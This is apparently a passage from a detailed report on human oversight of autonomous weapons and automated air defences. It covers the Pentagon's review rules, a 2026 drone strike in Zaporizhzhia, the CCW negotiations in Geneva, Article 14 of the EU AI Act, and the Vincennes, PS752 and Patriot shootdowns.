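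Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review. It also cites an official who declined in 2023 to discuss individual systems. The lack of known reviews could mean that few weapons needed one, because the exemptions are so broad, or that reviews took place in secret.

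A later survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered the Pentagon's separate guidelines on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials from four said their requirements did not align with the guidelines. The ten were drawn from more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not show how common these problems are across the department. However, they cast doubt on whether anyone would notice if the operating environment changed.

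The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says no new version had appeared by the end of September. News coverage up to 4 December mentions none either, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, although a quiet reissue could have gone unnoticed.

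Congress may write the central phrase into law before then. A committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not specify what that judgement would look like.

### A category in place of a target at Zaporizhzhia

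The directive's definition of a "specific target group" excludes a general class of objects, such as a model of tank. An operator who selects a particular formation of tanks has chosen the targets, but one who sets a weapon to search for tanks has given it only a category, from which the weapon will select targets.

A drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appears to have worked in the second way. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, relaying a New York Times investigation, Russian operators launched it with about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

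The physical evidence of how the drones flew is fairly strong. Investigators found video cameras but no antennas that could connect them to an operator. Two of the drones contained a small commercial computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin. Its contents were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack.

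Accounts of what the drone did in its last seconds rest on inference. The Hindustan Times calls propane tanks "most likely" the target, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* says the software "appeared" to use visual recognition and the target was "believed to be" the tanks. The code shows what the drone could look for. Together with the flight path and the point of impact, it supports a reasonable inference that the drone identified a tank, selected it and then missed. Ukrainian officials and commanders supplied much of the evidence and have an obvious interest in the case, though that does not make their reading of the hardware wrong.

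The case is therefore good evidence of authority given for a category, but it says little about misidentification because, if the reconstruction is right, the software may have recognised a propane tank correctly and the drone missed it. Authorising a whole category still creates a risk of misidentification. A tank that supplies a hospital may look just like one at a military fuel depot, and a classifier that has learned only the shape cannot determine whose it is or what it is for. Nobody could check, because the operators had no link to the aircraft.

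Both sides also use drones whose targets are chosen by a person. An operator picks out a vehicle, and the software follows it for the last few seconds even if jamming cuts the link. The operator has looked at the vehicle but can still misidentify it. The Hindustan Times notes that the two kinds of drone can share the same airframe, camera and computer, so it may take wreckage to prove which kind carried out a strike.

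### The Geneva mandate and the dispute over binding rules

That drone was part of the background when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The 128 parties, which decide by consensus, agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be a binding protocol.

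The UN expert group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the new text requires states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and that Russia refused the word "negotiate". The group's task is now to draft an agreement rather than parts of one, but any single state can still block it.

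Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 states favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some coverage also gives a figure of 163 states, which comes from a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations in October and does not need consensus. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, cites diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the US delegates were looking for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany and Japan among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

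The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. It argues that the person who activates an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC defines it, does not choose or even know the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, yet the law requires people to distinguish civilians from combatants. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the resulting concern about an accountability gap, since legal duties fall on states and individuals, not machines. After a wrong strike, a commander might say that the software chose the target, while the programmer might respond that the commander chose the area.

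The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough because the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to those who launch an autonomous weapon, just as it does to those who fire artillery. It is hard to dispute that the ban applies, including to what happened in Zaporizhzhia. But existing law does not specify how narrow a target category must be, how long the weapon may search, or when a person must be able to stop it. A treaty could settle those points, although wording such as "context appropriate human judgment and control", which Al-Monitor quotes from the draft discussed in March, would leave most of them open.

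RTVI, again relaying the Washington Post, reports that an earlier version of the text required a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike, and that US and Russian diplomats got this requirement removed at the September session. The account relies on three unnamed sources, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions. A Reuters report from the time by Le Poidevin also cites two diplomatic sources who described late changes and deletions by the two countries.

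The deleted check would have directly addressed cases like Zaporizhzhia. If applied literally to every automated weapon, it would also have stopped a close-in gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile. A workable rule probably needs to treat these two kinds of case differently. For example, it could require individual approval where there is time for it, and strict limits on area, duration and target type where there is not.

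Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but wants people to keep the decision to fire in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed him towards the same supposed enemy position. He authorised fire, and two of his own Rangers were wounded.

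His experience supports his conclusion less well than he suggests, because a person with several sources and full authority approved the mistake. He may also be too confident that objects in the sky are easy to tell apart, since US Patriots misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles in Iraq in 2003. Still, a category that is safe enough over open water could be reckless on a street, which contains many more harmless people and objects that resemble a threat.

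### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and calls for designs that help people stay aware of it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

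Article 14 sets an extra condition for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a watch list. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as a passport gate that confirms a traveller's claimed identity. It also does not cover a camera that detects guns, because that camera identifies an object, not a person.

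As with two officers on a ship, a second reviewer who follows the first adds little. Requiring the reviewers to work "separately" guards against this, but they may still make the same mistake if both see the same blurred picture of a lookalike.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The other duties in Article 14 still apply there.

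A different part of the Act bans the police from using live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as searching for a missing person. Each use normally needs advance approval from a court or independent authority. In an urgent case the police may start first, provided they request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The police could still arrest the wrong person before the authority decides, and deleting the data would not undo that arrest.

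The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not govern Aegis, Phalanx or an attack drone. If a police force adopts a military recognition system for civil work, the Act can apply to that system.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The restrictions on live face recognition by police have applied since February 2025.

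## Airliners shot down in error

Airliners were shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and near Tehran in 2020, although procedures in both cases required someone with authority to approve the shot. A US Navy captain approved the 1988 shot after hearing reports that his own ship's radar data contradicted. The missile operator near Tehran reportedly fired without approval.

### The gunboats and the late take-off

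On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian gunboats had been threatening merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system recorded the radar data and most of the operators' button presses on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the tapes with the crew's testimony.

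The crew had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iraqi forces had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, and revised rules then allowed captains to fire without waiting for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and F-14s flew daily patrols from there for the next eight days. Warnings had also gone out about a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

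Ships in the task force had standing orders to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship fired, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent. A captain could infer that intent if the aircraft kept approaching after a warning, so the crew could fire at an aircraft without identifying it.

That morning gunboats fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats at high speed, and the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. Two boats turned towards the ships, which opened fire at 06:43 Universal Time. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board, and flew straight towards the fighting. At 06:50 a round jammed in the cruiser's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to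 bring its other gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment across the darkened room where the crew ran the battle.

### How the airliner became an F-14

The cruiser's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, but the operators could not tell its size from the echo. One of them gave it the standing label as it crossed the coast. No automatic alert rule in Aegis responded to the track during the engagement, so people made the judgements that followed.

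The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that air traffic control uses. Military aircraft can send Mode III too, so the reply did not prove that the aircraft was civil. The identification supervisor then saw code 1100 on a separate IFF readout. That code was in Mode II, a military mode that the Airbus had no equipment to send. US intelligence associated the code with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14 to the room.

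Fogarty traced the error to the way the readout worked. An operator sets a range gate, the patch of sky from which the readout accepts replies, and the gate does not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, then left the gate near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have supplied the reply. Nobody has identified that aircraft, but the explanation fits the tapes. The main computer, which ties each reply to a track, recorded only the civil code for Flight 655.

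The airline timetable should have been a check on this. The supervisor looked at it when the track first appeared, but no scheduled flight matched the actual take-off time. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the US Navy's history command, adds that the darkness of the room and a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai contributed to the mistake.

Within a minute, an operator had tagged the symbol "F-14" on the large screen, and the air-warfare officer next to Captain William Rogers had radioed the task force commander on another ship to report an inbound F-14. The officer said that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no time to verify the identification, so this second approval added nothing to the evidence. One officer stood up and called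 out that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

The ship's radio warnings went unanswered. Fogarty counts five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, while Cox counts seven and three. The navy briefed ships not to expect commercial aircraft to answer on the military channel. Some warnings addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" and gave its course and speed, while others addressed an Iranian fighter, so a pilot who heard them might not have known they were for him. Flight 655's crew was also busy talking to air traffic controllers on frequencies the cruiser was not using. The cruiser's only suitable radio was tuned to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

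Captain Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He ordered the crew to illuminate it with a fire-control radar, but they did not do so in time. As the aircraft closed, he decided to fire and turned the firing key at 06:54:05, three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the threat. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away at 06:54:43.

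The launch procedure required other steps, which the crew struggled to complete. One operator requested a guidance radar for the target 23 times without success because a junior air-warfare coordinator had not completed his part of the sequence. The coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons when his console prompted him to select a weapon, and found the right one three seconds after the captain turned the key. These steps ensured that the crew gave its commands in the correct order, but none checked whose aircraft the target was.

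### A descending fighter and a climbing airliner

By the time of the launch, several people in the room believed the aircraft was diving at the ship and accelerating. The table compares what crew members reported or later recalled with the data on the tapes. Distances are in nautical miles and speeds in knots.

| Time and distance | Crew's reports and recollections | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
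| 06:50, 34 miles | F-14 sending Mode II code 1100 | Mode III code 6760 only; 6,160 feet; 334 knots |
| 06:52, 25 to 20 miles | One operator: starting to descend | Still climbing; 8,400 feet at 25 miles, 9,200 feet at 22 |
| 06:53, about 15 miles | 7,700 or 7,800 feet; 450 knots | About 11,000 feet and climbing; 371 to 382 knots |
| 06:54, launch, 10 miles | 7,800 feet and descending; 445 knots | 12,950 feet and climbing; 385 knots |

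The tapes are the better evidence because Fogarty's analysts found no fault in the system, and witnesses on another ship, USS Sides, also remembered a climbing aircraft transmitting a civil code.

Some of the figures the crew remembered may date from after the launch. One witness remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty worked out that the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, while it was falling into the sea. The ship's written report, sent almost ten hours later, also gave the altitude as 7,800 feet, and the speed as 445 knots. Shipmates who discussed the event or read that report could have come to remember the same figures, so their agreement is not strong evidence that several people independently misread a display before the launch.

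Even the timing of the reported descent is uncertain. The main source was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and height over an internal voice circuit. He testified that he reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and at nine. According to the tapes, the aircraft was 12 miles away five seconds before Captain Rogers turned the key and ten miles away 14 seconds after. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, he first reported a descent at about the moment of the decision or just after it. But Rogers recalled the descent as one of his reasons for firing, and the air-warfare officer remembered continuous reports. The coordinator's circuit is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded.

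The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it settled the issue, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

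### Four explanations for the false reports

A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested that the coordinator, once convinced that the track was an F-14, unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". His expectation had some basis in experience. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. But crews had chosen which aircraft to challenge, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in one week of July.

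Stress and expectation can explain why a man might read rising numbers as falling ones, but the doctors who offered this theory arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and it would fit almost any mistake in the same direction. Fogarty also considered simpler possibilities: the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or he might have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for the altitude. Stress also does not explain the Mode II reading, which probably came from a real signal and a badly placed range gate.

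A second explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and the cruiser's computer correctly merged the two and kept the second number. The network then reused 4474 for a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, when Rogers asked about 4474, the crew truthfully answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the Navy jet instead of the airliner.

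The tapes give Cox's account some support. At 06:51 a British warship transmitted track number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a minute later an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected it. The aircraft's speed was 448 knots, very close to the figure the crew remembered for the supposed F-14. Fogarty rejected a "track crossover" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link, but this does not rule out that someone asked about the airliner by its old number. The system could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had selected on their consoles, so nobody can check the exchange Cox describes.

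However, the mix-up cannot fully explain the coordinator's reports of a descent, which came after the number 4474 had disappeared from the system. It disappeared 40 seconds after the operator selected it, no later than about 06:53:40. A stray reading from the navy jet could have first suggested a fast, descending aircraft, but someone then kept repeating this while the consoles showed the airliner climbing.

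The display design made the error hard to notice. The large screens showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show altitude as it changed. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small console display. One screen showed the airway as a single line, slightly west of its true centre, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, but it was well inside the corridor. After visiting a mock-up, Crowe recommended that the navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

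Better displays might have let Captain Rogers catch a false altitude report, but the lack of them does not explain why an operator with the correct altitude in front of him gave a false one. Rogers had kept his own screen on the gunboats. The air-warfare officer beside him also had the correct altitude on a small display but did not look at it. He later said that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who were reporting.

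Command decisions made it unlikely that that officer would check. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare specialist to the seat next to him and also made him the radio link to the task force. An officer who had not completed the formal qualification took over the coordinator's post, and Crist concluded that the change removed a second check on the information. Rogers had also taken the ship into a gunfight that split his attention. Cox reports that commanders of other ships blamed his aggressiveness for the situation. That criticism helps explain why he had so little time, but not how an airliner was mistaken for a fighter.

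The most convincing account combines these explanations. The standing order led the crew to assume the aircraft was hostile, and a misplaced range gate led them to identify it as an F-14. They were busy fighting gunboats and did not recheck either label. Their mistaken belief that it was descending then reinforced their nearly settled view that it was a threat. Crowe argued in the captain's defence that the crew would have treated an unidentified "assumed hostile" track the same way as an F-14. If he was right, correcting the IFF error alone would not have saved the airliner, and the presumption in the standing order was at least as important as any mistake made on board. Crist ordered a correction to that presumption.

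### What USS Sides concluded

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its operators read a civil code and judged the track to be a regular Iranian passenger flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement in the room and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

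The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, had heard the F-14 report but decided that the track was not a threat. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, he based this on how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft, and past experience. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Cox goes further and says that Carlson judged the track to be an airliner. The difference matters because a captain who thinks a fighter is harmless to his own ship has less reason to interrupt another captain than one who believes an airliner is about to be shot down.

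According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave Rogers a better picture than his own. The data link automatically shared the track's position and number, but someone had to raise any doubt about its identity by radio. Instead, the Vincennes announced over the voice channel that the track was an F-14. Sides broadcast the last warning to the airliner on the international frequency.

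Carlson's judgement was easier to reach because his ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was crossing his path rather than flying at him. But he reached a better conclusion with less capable equipment and the same false label from the Vincennes, which shows that a person could have rejected the identification with the evidence available at the time.

### The misaligned launcher near Tehran

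On 8 January 2020, at about 02:00 Tehran time, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi air bases used by US and allied forces, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps put its air defences on the highest alert and moved mobile missile units around the capital, some of them close to Imam Khomeini International Airport. The airport stayed open, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off at 06:12. Two missiles brought it down, killing all 176 people on board.

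No equivalent of the Vincennes tapes is public for Flight 752. The two main accounts are the final report of Iran's accident investigation board, published in March 2021, and the findings of a Canadian forensic team, given in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Neither government was neutral, since Iran had shot down the aircraft and Canada had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to seek reparations. The Canadian team also relied partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check.

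Iran says that the missile unit moved at 04:54 and that its crew did not realign it properly afterwards. The Canadian report, citing Iran, gives the error as 105 degrees, though Iranian investigators have also used 107. If the airliner was exactly southeast of the launcher, on a bearing of 135 degrees, and flying northwest, an error of 105 degrees would make it appear to the southwest, on a bearing of 240 degrees, and approaching from the direction of Iraq. An aircraft that had just left Tehran's main airport would then look like the American response that the crew was expecting.

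By Iran's account, the operator had to contact a coordination centre before firing. The centre would help to distinguish hostile targets from airliners and would give or refuse approval. He tried to report the target, but the message did not get through. He launched the first missile without a reply and the second about 30 seconds later. Under the stated procedure, the lack of a reply meant that he was not authorised to fire either missile.

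If this account is right, the procedure had a gap, because the operator needed the centre's permission to launch a missile but could physically launch one without it. The rule that silence means no therefore worked only if he obeyed it, and he believed that his country was about to come under attack. The pause between the missiles gave him another chance to wait for the centre, but he launched the second without doing so.

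The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval. It thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire to lower levels than usual that night, but was very unlikely to have given it to the individual operator. These findings carry some weight because the team was otherwise keen to show that responsibility lay higher up. They are still weak evidence, because the orders, radio logs and witnesses are in Iran, and a government that wanted to protect senior officers would have good reason to say that a junior one broke the rules.

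### Canada's case against blaming one operator

The Government of Canada report accepts that the operator probably misidentified the airliner but objects to Iran treating his errors as the whole explanation. It argues that an alignment error of more than 100 degrees should have been obvious to the unit's immediate commanders, because such a unit normally works as part of a network. Nine flights left the airport before Flight 752 that day, eight of them after Iran fired its missiles at Iraq. Each would have appeared on a misaligned radar to come from the wrong direction. If the operator asked the coordination centre about them, as the procedure required, he and the centre had several chances to discover the fault.

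That argument depends on when the unit was operating. Iran says that it was on standby from the move until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. Four airliners departed in that time, and a unit on standby would have had no reason to query them. The Canadian team considers the standby claim implausible on a night of maximum alert, probably rightly. But it infers the earlier conversations from Iran's stated procedure, and its findings include no record of them. Logs from the coordination centre could settle the question.

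Its criticism of the wider plan does not depend on those logs. Iran put missile crews on high alert next to a busy airport, rated the risk of misidentification as "low", and issued no warning to airlines about the area around Tehran. The only one of its safety measures that applied to Flight 752 required air traffic control to coordinate with the military before any departing aircraft could start its engines. Someone in the air defence sector should therefore have known that an airliner was about to leave, yet the missile operator treated it as an attacker. Iran has not explained how that information was supposed to reach him.

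The Canadian team found no evidence that jamming caused the message to fail. Iranian military officials suggested that the system was overloaded, either because the network lacked capacity or because the people at the centre had too much to process, and the team considers this plausible. Planners could have expected an overload, since many units call at once during a mass alert. Iran has not said whether a backup existed.

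*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a republished edition of the Canadian report, reduces Iran's explanation to four steps: misalignment, defective communication, misidentification, and a launch without approval. Iran gave no substantive information about the operator's training and supervision or how commanders validated targets, and it did not say what the military had changed since. Canada also accuses Iran of bulldozing the crash site before investigators arrived. Without this evidence, nobody outside Iran can tell whether the operator ignored a clear rule or worked in a system where crews routinely fired without a reply from command.

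### Approval on false reports and approval that never came

On the Vincennes, the approval step worked as the navy had designed it. The captain had the authority to fire, consulted his superior, let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had said he would shoot, and then turned the key himself. Both men approved firing on an airliner that they believed was an F-14. A useful check would have needed a source other than the crew's reports, such as the altitude on the air-warfare officer's console or the judgement of the operators on the Sides.

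In the shootdown near Tehran, the coordination centre might have had such information, since the military had to clear departures from the airport. If the operator's message had arrived, the centre could have looked southwest, found nothing there, and asked him to check his alignment. It might also have trusted his report of a fast target from Iraq and approved the shot. Iran's account shows that he fired without an answer, but it cannot show whether the centre would have refused permission.

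The two cases therefore need different remedies. A technical lock that prevents a launch until the centre responds could have stopped the operator in Tehran, but it would leave the unit defenceless whenever communications fail. The lock would not have saved Iran Air 655, because the task force commander had already agreed.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

In a more recent case, the public record does not yet show whether anyone approved the shot. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, Russia, crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026) says that preliminary findings suggested air defences may have affected the aircraft as it approached Grozny. Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*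 (2026) names a Russian Pantsir-S system but does not say who made that finding. President Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İki yıl önce düşen Azerbaycan uçağına ilişkin yeni görüntüler ortaya çıktı*. *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (Петрова, 2026) reports that the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement with compensation in April 2026, but the settlement does not establish how a crew identified its target. Kazakhstan published an interim report in December 2025, and on 20 March 2026 its deputy prime minister said that the international commission had received all the expert assessments and would present its final conclusions in the coming months. News coverage of new crash footage in November 2026 mentions no final report, so the inquiry had probably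 not published one by then.

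## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. People on the Vincennes had misread or misreported correct data from their computer, whereas the Patriot crews had to notice that their equipment had wrongly identified an aircraft as an incoming missile. Their ability to do so depended on the system's mode, how much time they had and what else they could see.

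### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

A Patriot crew must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode and can only veto it in automatic mode. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement once the mode is on.

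An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, but Patriot watches lower airspace that is full of aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a crew to control each step of an engagement.

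There were warning signs in that war. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false alarms of missile attack in the Kuwait theatre, and separately lists the cases in which Patriots detected false targets. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode. But the Army came home proud of Patriot and more confident in automatic mode. Even Patriot's success against missiles was doubtful. According to an unofficial copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, congressional auditors later credited it with no more than four of 47 Iraqi Scuds.

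### How a descending jet can resemble a missile

Patriot's software sorts tracks largely by how they move. A ballistic missile follows an arc determined mostly by gravity, so a computer can estimate where it came from and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so it comes down towards that radar. An aircraft can turn, level out or slow down, but it may fly for a minute or so without doing any of these.

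The Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when the Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) puts it about 16 miles from the battery at that moment. A straight line from the aircraft to the battery would have sloped down at about 12 degrees. A landing jet normally descends less steeply than that and would pass high overhead, so a test of whether the track was aimed at the radar might have excluded the Tornado. However, some anti-radiation missiles fly a shallow path and dive only at the end, so criteria broad enough to catch every such missile will also catch some jets.

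The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the RAF inquiry, says that Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, so every anti-radiation missile alarm in Iraq was false, although no crew could have known that in March.

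### The RAF Tornado

The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the system displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply, and fired.

The label also determined whether the crew was allowed to shoot. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Because the system classified the track as a missile rather than an unidentified aircraft, the self-defence rules applied, and the RAF board found that the crew complied with them. The board also concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

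A working transponder would have prevented the engagement. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF transponder had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had successfully tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the flight. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow them because they did not know theirs had failed.

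Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It may have mattered less than the board thought, because a transponder without power would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery was also isolated, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a wider view of the air battle would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The people who wrote the return routes had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed. The Tornado flew into danger even though it followed the published heights and speeds.

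According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. If it had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track once the jet's flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

Hawley's 2007 study gives a much shorter time, less than 10 seconds. The RAF's figure is better supported because its board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. The two figures may also measure different things, such as the whole warning time and the time left for the final decision. The Times adds that the jet was a minute's flying time away when the missile hit it, but that would mean a speed of 16 miles a minute, well above the speed of sound. At 250 metres a second,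 a more likely speed for an aircraft coming in to land, the jet would have needed about another 100 seconds to reach the battery. If the distance is right, the crew could have watched the track for longer and still had time to shoot.

No public account clearly states which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile, and its remark about waiting implies that they chose when to fire. This suggests semi-automatic mode. But Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and says that a later order let the system "remain" in automatic, implying it was already in that mode. FlightGlobal reports that the system was in "autonomous mode", but the RAF summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating without its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Human approval is the more likely reading because the RAF's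 account is the most detailed. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew's decision was to not stop the launch.

The two governments also explained the loss differently. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and disciplined no one. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament on the same day that the loss had no single cause. The British explanation is more useful, because transponders will sometimes fail, and criteria that classify a jet as a missile when its transponder is silent leave no margin for such failures.

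### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Patriot could then select a target, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This in effect required human authorisation to fire, where people otherwise had only a veto. But the order to prepare was not separate from the order to fire, because once the system had a target, making a launcher ready would cause it to fire.

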